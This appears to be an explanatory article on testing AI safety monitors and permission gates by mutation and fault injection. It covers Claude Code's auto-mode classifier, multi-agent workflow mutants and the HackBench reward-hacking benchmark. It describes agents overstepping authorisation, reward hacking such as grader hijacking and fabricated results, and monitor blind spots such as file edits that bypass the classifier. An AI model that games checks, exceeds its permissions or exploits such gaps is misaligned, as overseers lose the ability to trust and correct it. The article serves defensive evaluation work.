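# Mutation testing and fault injection for AI safety monitors

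## What it takes for a monitor to fire

Mutation testing and fault injection are two ways of testing a safeguard by damaging something on purpose. In mutation testing, an engineer makes one small change to a program, such as deleting a rule, and checks whether the program's tests fail. In fault injection, the engineer makes a component fail, slow down or return bad data, and watches how the rest of the system responds. Both are old methods in software engineering, and they also suit the safeguards around AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser. Many of these safeguards are monitors, which automatically check an agent's actions, outputs or reasoning and can raise an alert. Others are policy gates, which run before an action and can block it.

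A monitor fires when it raises the alert or blocks the action that its specification calls for. Monitors need deliberate testing because the events they should catch are rare. If a monitor has raised no alert for a month, the agent may be behaving well or the monitor may be broken, and the two cases look the same from outside.

In August 2026 a developer of agent monitors described one that could not fire. It was meant to catch attackers who spread a harmful job over many sessions so that no single session looks risky. Its ledger carried part of each session's risk score over to the next session under the same identity, and the carried score decayed with time. All 24 of its unit tests, each a check on one small piece of the code, passed. But an attacker just below the alert level would have had to inherit 0.12 to trigger an alert. The developer had capped the ledger's score at 0.20 and set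 the carry-over at one half, so a session could inherit at most 0.10.

The 24 tests correctly verified the ledger's arithmetic, but none checked whether the total could ever reach the alert level. The developer discovered the problem only by writing a probe that attacked the ledger. With the cap repaired, the ledger could fire, but it also multiplied false alarms on harmless sessions by between 2.16 and 5.42, and the developer judged the repaired ledger unfit to deploy. All this is self-reported by a developer with a business in the area, although the results are unfavorable to the developer's own work.

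### The pipeline, stage by stage

The ledger broke at one point in the monitoring pipeline, which is everything between an agent's action and a response to it. A violation has to get through the whole pipeline before anyone responds.

First, some component has to record the action. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant for internal use, that switched off logging as well as blocking, so flagged traffic never reached review. The record then has to reach a monitor that covers this kind of action. The monitor's classifier scores the record, and the score has to cross a threshold, which the ledger's score never could. Finally, the alert has to reach a person, who has to recognise the violation and act on it.

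The chance of a response is the product of the chances at each stage:

$$P(\text{response}) = P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{routed} \mid \text{captured}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{routed}) \times P(\text{delivered} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{delivered})$$

With some invented but unremarkable numbers:

| Stage | Chance it works, given that the earlier stages did | Running product |
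|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Routing | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Classifier | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Alert delivery | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Reviewer acts | 0.80 | 0.66 |

No single stage in the table looks alarming, but a third of violations get no response. A perfect classifier would raise the share that get a response only to 0.74, while improving the reviewers from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.79.

Each factor in the product is conditional on the earlier stages having worked, so the stages don't need to be independent. But the result can be wrong if a team measures the factors in separate tests. Suppose it tests its reviewers on blatant violations and gets 0.95. If most violations that reach reviewers in practice barely crossed the threshold, using 0.95 will make the pipeline look better than it is.

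Physical security engineers do the same calculation for fences and guards. Snell (2014), in training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, multiplies four chances for each point where an intruder might trip a sensor: that the sensor detects the intruder, that someone assesses the alarm correctly, that the guards arrive in time, and that they win. In Snell's worked example, an early sensor with only a 0.35 chance of detection contributes 0.30 to the defence, because the guards will almost certainly arrive in time. A later sensor with a 0.75 chance contributes barely more, 0.34, because the guards then have only a 50% chance of arriving in time. The last sensor detects half of all intruders but contributes only about 0.01. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's transcripts hours afterwards may prevent very little even if it detects a great deal, although a late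 alert can still help with repairs.

Snell's intruder passes five sensors, which together have a 0.56 chance of stopping the attack. An agent that takes many forbidden steps likewise gives a monitor many chances to catch it. But those chances may not add up as they would with separate sensors, because a monitor with a blind spot for one kind of action will probably miss the tenth instance for the same reason it missed the first.

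Companies publish information about only part of the product above. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about monitors that review their internal agents after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human, and later filters can discard flagged ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Outsiders could then multiply these three figures to roughly approximate the product.

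### A working gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's machine. In Manual mode, it stops for the user's approval before most of these actions. In Auto mode, a policy gate handles the approval instead. Anthropic began making Auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and it is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

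Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. In the first, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, run unchecked, as do actions that match a rule the user has set to "always allow". (Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let any code through, such as blanket shell access.) File edits inside the project directory, the second tier, also run unchecked, on the reasoning that a developer can review them in version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, subagent launches, and file operations outside the project.

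The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, that outputs a single token, yes or no. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model goes over the same input again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%. But because the reasoning stage can only overturn blocks, never add them, it can also let through dangerous actions that the filter caught. On a small set of real cases where Claude had overstepped, the share let through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

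In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving an action. It also removed tool results, because they can carry hostile instructions planted in a web page or file. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic also tried other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Using tool calls alone gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

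Anthropic has since widened the input a little. According to its current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent, but no longer receives read-only lookups. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks the repository's status and passes the result to the classifier. The input also includes whether a push is going to a public or private destination, since the same push can be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public.

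When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. A gate also needs a rule for whether to fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it, when the check itself breaks. Auto mode mostly fails closed, so Claude Code denies the action if the classifier returns no verdict. Subagents are a partial exception. The classifier is supposed to review a subagent's finished work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work first.

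### Counting the errors

An outside test of auto mode provides real counts for defining the usual error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request had a clear purpose but was deliberately vague about details such as which targets were in bounds. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. A judge model compared each action with a list of authorised targets, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 50.

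| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the gate blocks, which is 27 of 142 (19%). The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of true violations that it lets through, which is 115 of 142 (81%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, which is 22 of 111 (20%). Precision is the share of blocked actions that were true violations, which is 27 of 49 (55%).

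Recall should be reported with the false-positive rate. Here the two are almost equal, so auto mode blocked authorised actions at about the same rate as unauthorised ones, and on this workload a block gave almost no information about whether the action was allowed. The developer of the ledger found the same problem in another monitor, which blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of matching harmless ones. The 50.0% alone would make that monitor look merely mediocre. Precision should be reported with the proportion of actions that are violations, because it depends on that proportion, and more than half of the actions in this test were unauthorised.

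These numbers are a poor guide to auto mode in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, tested the April 2026 version, and warn against extrapolating to production traffic. But the results do illustrate a more general point, that recall depends on routing as well as on the classifier. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 were file edits inside the project, which were never sent to the classifier. The classifier therefore received 91 of the 142 (0.64) and caught 27 of those 91 (0.30). The product of these two rates is the overall recall of 0.19.

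No improvement to the classifier could have caught those 51, because it never checked them. They typically arose when the agent could not find the command-line tool it expected and edited the underlying state file directly, which had the same effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, used a much later version of Claude Code, in which file operations that the program already allows inside the working directory still skipped the classifier. Anthropic now sends edits to certain protected paths for review.

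### Testing the monitor and testing its tests

Suppose a team plants fifty forbidden actions and a monitor catches forty-five. The team has learned something about recall by varying the behaviour while keeping the monitor fixed, but it doesn't know whether anyone would notice if a colleague accidentally deleted one of the monitor's rules. To find that out, the team has to keep the test cases fixed, weaken the monitor on purpose, rerun the tests, and see whether any result changes. The weakened copy is called a mutant, and a test kills the mutant if its result differs between the mutant and the original.

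People often confuse whether a system works with whether its tests would detect a fault, but a good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, mutated systems in which several agents hand work to one another under written rules about who may use which tool. The original workflows may have been sound, but when a mutant silently dropped a restriction, the baseline test suites caught the change only 19 to 28% of the time.

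The ledger shows the opposite failure. Its 24 tests would probably have killed most mutants of the arithmetic, such as one with the decay rate doubled. But no test could have killed a mutant with the ledger's alert deleted, because the original never raised that alert and the two would behave identically. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score, which is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that could be killed. The ledger could therefore have had an excellent mutation score even though its alert never worked. A single planted violation, such as a long run of sessions just below the alert level, would have exposed the fault.

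Evidence on both questions comes from experiments that weaken rules, plant violations in agent transcripts, or break parts of the pipeline while it runs. Scheduled test signals show how long a monitor that has stopped working can go unnoticed, and planted requests test the human reviewers at the end of the chain. Incident reports add cases that occurred outside of tests.

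## Weakening the rules to see whether the tests notice

Checking tests by breaking the program dates from the 1970s. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, noticed that tests which uncover simple errors in a program often uncover much more complex ones. If that holds, an engineer can judge a set of tests by planting simple errors and counting how many the tests catch.

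A tool makes the mutants by applying a fixed list of mutation operators, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", deleting a statement or altering a constant. The course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a if a < b and b otherwise.

| Change to the function | Test with a = 2, b = 1 | Test with a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a < b with a > b | killed | killed |
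| Delete the comparison, so that the function always returns b | survives | killed |
| Replace a < b with a ≤ b | survives | survives |

An engineer who had written only the test with a = 2 and b = 1 would see the "always returns b" mutant survive and know which test to add. No test can kill the "a ≤ b" mutant, because it takes a different path only when the two numbers are equal, and then both paths return the same value. Equivalent mutants like this one are left out of the count, so the single test has a mutation score of 1/(3 − 1) = 1/2, and both tests together score 2/2.

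Equivalent mutants complicate the calculation because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues showed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980) that any automatic method for producing a complete set of mutant-killing tests would have to solve that problem. So engineers inspect the surviving mutants by hand, or filter out the obvious equivalents and leave the rest in. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and nobody has spotted them, a perfect set of tests scores only 0.90.

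Using planted errors to judge whether tests would catch real ones rests on two assumptions. The first, which Budd and colleagues call the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a competent programmer's work is correct or close to correct, so small changes are the right errors to plant. The second is the coupling effect, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's observation about simple and complex errors. For a monitor's rules, the competent programmer hypothesis is plausible for slips, such as deleting a line while tidying up or typing 0.8 for 0.08. Deleting a rule imitates forgetting it, but no mutation operator can imitate the absence of a rule that nobody thought of.

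### Whether scores track real faults

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the coupling effect using 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, and about 230,000 mutants. When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test that exposes it. If mutants are good stand-ins for real faults, that new test should also kill some mutants that the older tests missed. It did so for 73% of the faults.

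That leaves 95 faults. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or additional mutation operators would have covered 32 of them, but they could find no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to rework it. (The ledger that could never raise its alert is somewhat similar, since its parts worked as written but the design was at fault.) The new test also killed few additional mutants, two on average, when it ran only lines of code that the older tests already ran.

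Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, even after controlling for how much code each suite ran. But they did not control for the number of tests. A larger suite will kill more mutants and find more faults because of its size, so the two figures can rise together even if mutation score is a poor predictor of fault detection among suites of the same size.

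*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) removed the effect of test suite size by comparing suites of equal size, using 231 faults from Java programs and 68 from C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when it was held constant. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, so a score averages a few informative mutants with many irrelevant ones.

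Papadakis and colleagues did find some support for mutation testing when they compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The difference was statistically significant for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. For those faults, the high-scoring suites' chance of finding the fault was better by 11% on average for Java and 46% for C.

Pushing a mutation score to the top of its range seems to produce better tests, but a middling score is a poor guide to how many real faults a suite will find. A team that mutates its monitor's rules should therefore treat the weakened rules that no test caught as a list of tests to write. It should not report a mutation score of 0.9 as a 90% detection rate for the monitor.

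### Mutants written by language models

Traditional tools apply the same operators everywhere and generate many uninteresting mutants. A language model can instead write a mutant that resembles a particular kind of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) system, which uses this approach.

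ACH starts from an earlier privacy bug. A language model rewrites a piece of code so that it contains a similar bug. ACH keeps this mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests, which means the tests have a gap. The model then judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If it is not, the model writes a new test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

ACH took 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's Android apps and produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these as behaving differently from the original code and generated 571 tests that kill them. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, but of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant. Nearly half of the 571 tests ran no new lines of code, so a team selecting tests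 by code coverage alone would have discarded them.

Many of the 9,095 mutants were equivalent to the original code. A quarter were word-for-word identical to it, and in a sample that Foster and colleagues checked by hand, another quarter differed only in a comment. One such comment described a bug that the model had not actually introduced. These comments could mislead the model when it judged equivalence, and it found fewer than half of the equivalent mutants (a recall of 0.47). Once ordinary code stripped the comments and discarded identical copies, the combined recall rose to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute this result to the mutants, most of which were either plainly different or plainly equivalent, rather than to the model's insight.

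A safety team could use the same method with an incident report in place of the privacy bug. The team would give a model the account of how a monitor failed and have it write a rule change that would cause a similar failure.

Showing the model the existing tests also helps. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a short Python problem with a correct solution, and told them to introduce a subtle bug that would pass the basic tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the bug was real. When the models could see the basic tests, 87.7% of their mutants on one benchmark and 79.1% on another passed those tests and failed a hidden one. When they couldn't, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%. The rate for a conventional rule-based tool was about 5%.

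These mutants are useful for finding gaps, but a mutation score computed from them would mean very little, because the model designed them to survive. The result is also worrying, because a model that can write a fault that passes all the visible tests could weaken a monitor the same way if it had permission to edit the monitor's code.

### From code to access rules

A policy gate often consists of rules about who may do what, and such rules are easier to mutate than code because they are short and regular. Budd and colleagues studied mutants of decision tables as early as 1980. Each rule in a decision table has an entry of "yes", "no" or "don't care" for every condition, and a set of actions to take if the conditions match. Each mutant replaces a single "don't care" with "yes" or "no".

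The coupling effect is a theorem for these tables. If the tests exercise every rule and kill every mutant that differs from the original, then, under a few assumptions, they also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The number of tests needed grows with the number of entries in the table, not with the number of possible combinations of conditions, which doubles with each added condition.

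One of the assumptions is that no two rules lead to the same actions. Policy gates break it almost by definition, because they have many rules but usually only two actions, allow and block. In Budd and colleagues' example of what can go wrong, one table uses only conditions 1 and 3, taking one action if their answers match and another if they differ. A second table does the same with conditions 2 and 4. Eight test inputs are enough to kill every mutant of the first table, yet both tables take the same action on all eight. If these tables were gates, a team could replace the first with the second and a test suite with a perfect mutation score would still pass.

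This can be fixed easily if the gate logs the rule behind each decision and the tests check the rule as well as the verdict. Each rule then has a distinct result, as the theorem requires.

Evan Martin and Tao Xie applied mutation testing to modern access control in 2007, with operators for XACML, a standard language for writing access policies. One operator switches a rule from "permit" to "deny" or the reverse. A recent example of this approach is *Text2NGAC* (2026), which describes a pipeline of language models that turns written policies into a graph of permissions, followed by a step that verifies the graph. To test the verifier, its developers damaged correct graphs with eight mutation operators, making 30 mutants per operator for each dataset.

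The verifier caught none of the mutants that added a spurious connection to the graph. It derived the relevant tests from the written policy, which doesn't mention permissions that nobody intended to grant. The developers had shipped the verifier without noticing this gap. After they required every connection to point to its source sentence in the policy, detection rose to 100%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a randomly added connection has no source sentence and always fails this check. A wrong permission that a model extracted from a misread sentence would have a source and might pass. Still, the exercise took about 18 seconds per dataset and exposed a blind spot to excess permissions, which are the errors a safety team should worry about most.

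### Mutating a multi-agent workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh represent each of their multi-agent workflows as a graph of agents and tools. Each connection in the graph either allows an agent to use a tool, bars it from using a tool, or lets it hand the conversation to another agent. If an agent calls a tool it is barred from using, the software running the workflow blocks the call.

The running example is a small customer-service workflow from OpenAI's public toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to a specialist. The FAQ agent may look up answers, and the seat-booking agent may change a customer's seat. These two permissions leave four restrictions, one for each of the other pairings of the three agents with the two tools. The workflow also has four handoffs, two from the triage agent and two back to it. A complete set therefore has 13 tests: three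 that each reach one of the agents, two that each use a permission, four that each make a handoff, and four that each attempt a forbidden call. A language model turns each test into a customer's message.

The operators yield 35 mutants of this workflow, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh define three ways to kill one:

- By structure: the workflow uses different tools, makes different handoffs or records different blocked calls.
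- By outcome: the agent completes a task that it previously refused, or the reverse, or it takes its steps in a different order.
- By safety: an agent succeeds in making a call that the original workflow forbids.

Suppose a mutant removes the handoff from the triage agent to the FAQ agent. Any test with an FAQ question kills it, because the handoff and the lookup both disappear from the record. If a mutant makes the lookup tool return an error, the same agents and tools may still appear, but the customer gets no answer, so the mutant dies by outcome. If a mutant allows the FAQ agent to change seats, customers who ask ordinary questions get the same answers as before. This mutant dies by safety only if the FAQ agent actually changes a seat, so the obvious test is to ask the agent to change one.

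The full experiment used ten workflows, 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent runs. Since a language model can respond differently to the same message, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on each version. They counted a mutant as killed when at least two of its three runs differed from the original's majority behaviour.

They compared four test suites. The smoke-test suite imitates the quick checks a developer might write, covering the agents within two handoffs of the start and the tools those agents may use. The task-success suite reaches every agent and uses one permitted tool for each agent that has any. The random suite contains a tenth of all possible tests, and the reference suite contains all of them.

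| Suite | By structure (983 mutants) | By outcome (1,010 mutants) | By safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke tests | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Reference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even the best of the three ordinary suites caught only 99 of the 177 mutants that made a forbidden call possible. The scores for each of the fourteen operators, by outcome, show where the misses were:

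| What the mutant does | Mutants | Smoke tests | Task success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a handoff | 39 | 0.769 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Redirects a handoff | 95 | 0.684 | 0.474 | 0.389 |
| Reverses a handoff | 35 | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.657 |
| Adds a handoff | 112 | 0.554 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| Removes a permission | 62 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.710 |
| Redirects a permission to another tool | 154 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
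| Makes a tool return errors or garbled data | 62 | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.113 |
| Renames a tool | 45 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.867 |
| Turns a restriction into a permission | 125 | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Turns a permission into a restriction | 63 | 0.968 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Deletes a restriction | 100 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Removes an agent | 38 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.789 |
| Swaps two agents' instructions | 43 | 0.628 | 0.605 | 0.442 |
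| Erases an agent's instructions | 37 | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

Removing an agent or a permission usually breaks some task and makes its tests fail, but these tests mostly pass when a restriction is deleted, because every task still works. The low scores for erased instructions should also interest anyone whose safeguards are instructions in a prompt.

### How far to trust the scores

The reference suite's perfect scores follow from how the study defines a killable mutant. A mutant counts as killable only if some test connected to the changed element kills it, and the reference suite contains all of those tests, so it had to score 1.000, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge. The study excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants because they showed no structural difference under any of these tests. Some are presumably equivalent, but others may be real faults that the tests were too weak to reveal.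 If all 101 counted as misses, the reference suite's structural score would be 0.91, and its structural score for deleted restrictions would be 0.72.

The comparison between suites also has limits. The smoke tests are a stand-in produced by a simple procedure, not by a working developer. The reference suite is much larger than the others, so Papadakis and colleagues' warning about size applies. Some of its advantage comes from its tests of forbidden actions, but some must come from having more tests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The random suite should also contain tests of forbidden actions, because it samples from all 403 tests and 248 are of that kind, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that only the reference suite contains any.

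All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already old when the study appeared. A stronger model might carry out forbidden requests more competently or decline them more often, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

A more basic problem with the figure for deleted restrictions, 19 to 28%, is that Kahani and Bagherzadeh's explanation of it conflicts with their definition of the operator. In the definition, they say that deleting a restriction doesn't create a permission, so the tool stays uncallable. In the results, they attribute the low scores to the agent seldom using the new capability the deletion gives it. The counts favour the first account, since the tests could elicit the forbidden call in 116 of the 126 cases where a mutant turned a restriction into a permission, but in none of the 126 where it only deleted the restriction.

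If that reading is right, the ordinary suites mostly failed to detect that a guard had been removed while another barrier remained. Such a removal is worth catching because the next careless edit might remove the other barrier. But it isn't a live leak, and the 99 of 177 figure is the better measure of how well ordinary tests detect live leaks.

### Why a test has to attempt the forbidden action

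An ordinary test gives the workflow a legitimate job and does nothing to provoke misbehaviour, so a missing restriction can affect the result only if the agent happens to do something forbidden along the way. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that if agents never took a forbidden action unprompted, the ordinary suites would have scored zero by safety. Such tests therefore get worse at revealing a missing restriction as the agent gets better behaved, even though the restriction exists for when the agent behaves badly.

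Many of the tests check forbidden actions, because the number of forbidden agent-tool pairs multiplies as a workflow grows. In the largest of the ten workflows, with twelve agents and twelve tools, these make up 132 of the 167 tests. Such a test checks nothing if the agent doesn't attempt the forbidden action. This may explain the 10 of 126 cases where an explicit permission still produced no forbidden call.

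When a gate receives one proposed action at a time, a simpler approach is to leave out the agent and submit the forbidden action directly to the gate, so the test doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to attempt it. This skips the routing that determines which actions reach the gate, so a team still needs some end-to-end tests. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, most file edits inside the project never reach the classifier, so a test that submitted such an edit directly to the classifier would be falsely reassuring.

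### Mutating a model-based gate

None of these studies mutates a model-based gate like auto mode's. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) degrades the software diagrams that a model-based judge assesses, but does not change the judge itself.

In the nearest published work, *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) mutates the prompts of agents that have to follow a policy. A coding agent receives the prompt and an intended fault, such as letting customers act without an identity check, and rewrites the prompt so that it has the fault but still looks plausible. Rehan then runs an activation probe, a single case designed to show whether the agent's behaviour has changed, and discards the mutant if five attempts produce no change. Of the intended faults, 87% activated, and the test suites killed between 86% and 100% of the resulting mutants. These scores are high, probably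 partly because the tests came from the same specification that lists the intended faults.

The same approach should carry over to a gate, but this is an adaptation that still needs a study of its own. Four mutations seem most worth trying, because each imitates something that could plausibly happen by accident:

| Change to the gate | Accident that it imitates | Test that should kill it |
|---|---|---|
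| Delete one clause of the prompt | Someone shortens the prompt to save money | A violation that only this clause covers |
| Move the threshold | Someone recalibrates the gate to reduce complaints | Cases that score just above and just below the old threshold |
| Drop an input field | A change in the logging format loses the field | Two actions that are identical except in that field |
| Swap the model | The team picks a cheaper model, or the provider updates the current one | The hardest cases in the suite |

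In auto mode, for example, the dropped field could be the part of the classifier's input that shows whether code is being pushed to a public or a private destination. To check whether the tests can detect its loss, the team needs two cases that differ only in that destination, where the gate should block one and allow the other. If every test pushes to a public destination, a gate that has lost the field and blocks every push will still pass every test.

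If the planted violations are all blatant, they will score above a raised threshold as well as the original one, and the mutant will survive. To detect a raised threshold, the team needs violations that the original gate only just catches. A mutant can also make the gate too strict by lowering the threshold, and to detect that, the team needs harmless cases that the original gate only just allows. Harmless cases that closely match the violations are useful here for the same reason they are useful in measuring false positives.

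Deleted clauses are the hardest to interpret. If the team removes "block any command that deletes backups" and the gate still blocks those commands, another clause may cover them, or the model's training may make it block them anyway. The clause could be redundant, or it could matter only in cases the team hasn't thought of. An engineer can sometimes settle the question for rules in code by reading them, but for a language model the best anyone can do is search for a case where the prompts with and without the clause give different results, as Rehan's activation probes do. If the search fails, the team can reasonably leave the mutant out of the score, but it should publish how many mutants it left out, since exclusions can raise the score but never lower it.

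### Deciding a kill when the outputs vary

A language model may give different verdicts on the same input, so some differences between a mutant and the original are only noise.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's rule of two runs out of three removes some of the noise but not all of it. Suppose that on a certain test the original gate departs from its usual verdict in 10% of runs. A mutant that is identical to the original will then differ in at least two of three runs with probability

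$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

A suite kills a mutant if any of its tests does. Even if each test has only a 2.8% chance of a false kill, the chance of at least one across 20 such tests is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%. A simple control is to include an unaltered copy of the gate among the mutants. Any kill of that copy is noise, and a team that sees many should be suspicious of its mutation score.

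The voting rule can also miss mutants. If a mutant lets a forbidden action through in 30% of runs, a vote of two out of three will catch it only about 22% of the time. When a fixed rule in the original makes the action impossible, a vote is inappropriate because even one success proves that the rule is gone. Votes and averages are appropriate only for gates whose original version also varies between runs.

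For those gates it is better to compare rates. If the original blocks a planted violation in 19 of 20 runs and the mutant blocks it in 8 of 20, chance would almost never produce such a gap, and the team can record a kill. If the mutant blocks it in 16 of 20, the difference could easily be luck. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents whose behaviour varies, adds a third verdict to pass and fail for this situation, "inconclusive", which means that the test needs more runs. It would be a mistake to count inconclusive mutants arbitrarily as "survived" or "killed".

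Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes around 100 runs per scenario, if the test is to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and miss a real drop at most 10% of the time. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. Using more of the information in each run also helps. In one setting, comparing summaries of the agents' whole behaviour detected 86% of regressions, while comparing only passes and failures detected none. For a gate that produces a score, testers could similarly compare the scores themselves, since a mutant might lower every score by a tenth without changing a verdict.

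According to Bhardwaj, a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so repeating it hundreds of times is expensive. Testing a gate by itself is much cheaper because each run takes only one or two model calls on a fixed input, without running the agent.

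## Planting violations in recorded agent transcripts

To measure how many violations a monitor catches, rather than how good its tests are, a team needs violations whose locations it already knows. Agents don't reliably produce these. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, ran agents on machine-learning research tasks. The agents rarely cheated if their instructions forbade it, and the cheating that did occur was of only a few types. The researchers therefore wrote cheating into the transcripts of real runs. Their benchmark, HackBench, has 169 transcripts, 128 with planted cheating and 41 in which an agent cheated unprompted.

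### How a violation gets into an honest transcript

The cheating in HackBench is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues sorted it into eight categories:

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invents or duplicates results |
| Grader hijack | Changes the code that computes the score |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out test data to train, select or predict |
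| Omission | Leaves bad results out of the reported figure |
| Synthetic substitution | Swaps the required data, model or evaluation for an easier one |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data |
| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the scoring formula happens to reward |

The last two depend on the task. A monitor can recognise them only if it knows what honest progress on that task looks like.

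Planting a hack takes three steps:

1. Li and colleagues take a transcript of a real run, which contains the agent's reasoning, the commands it typed and the output it got back.
2. They pick a category, and a language model (GLM-5.2) inserts commands that carry out a hack of that kind.
3. The same model rewrites any later output that the hack would have changed, and leaves everything else alone.

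The third step matters because a careless insertion leaves contradictions that reveal it. Suppose the inserted command adds a thousand rows to a training file, but a later command that counts the rows still shows the old total. A monitor could detect this contradiction without detecting the cheating.

Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then audited each transcript. They checked that the inserted commands were reward hacking and that the later output was consistent with those commands. People resolved the cases where the two models disagreed.

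Unlike a live test, a recorded transcript lets researchers test any number of monitors on the same example without an agent having to do anything harmful. But the agent's later commands come from a run in which the planted hack never happened, so the agent doesn't build on the hack or try to hide it. A real violation might leave more traces than a planted one, or fewer if the agent covers them up.

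### What the monitors found

The median HackBench transcript is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The monitor read the task and the whole transcript, with every command numbered, and had to return the numbers of the hacking commands. Precision and recall here count commands within a transcript, and the F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

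If a transcript has one hacking command and the monitor returns it along with one innocent command, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Li and colleagues calculated all three for each transcript and then averaged them (here in percent):

| Model used as the monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
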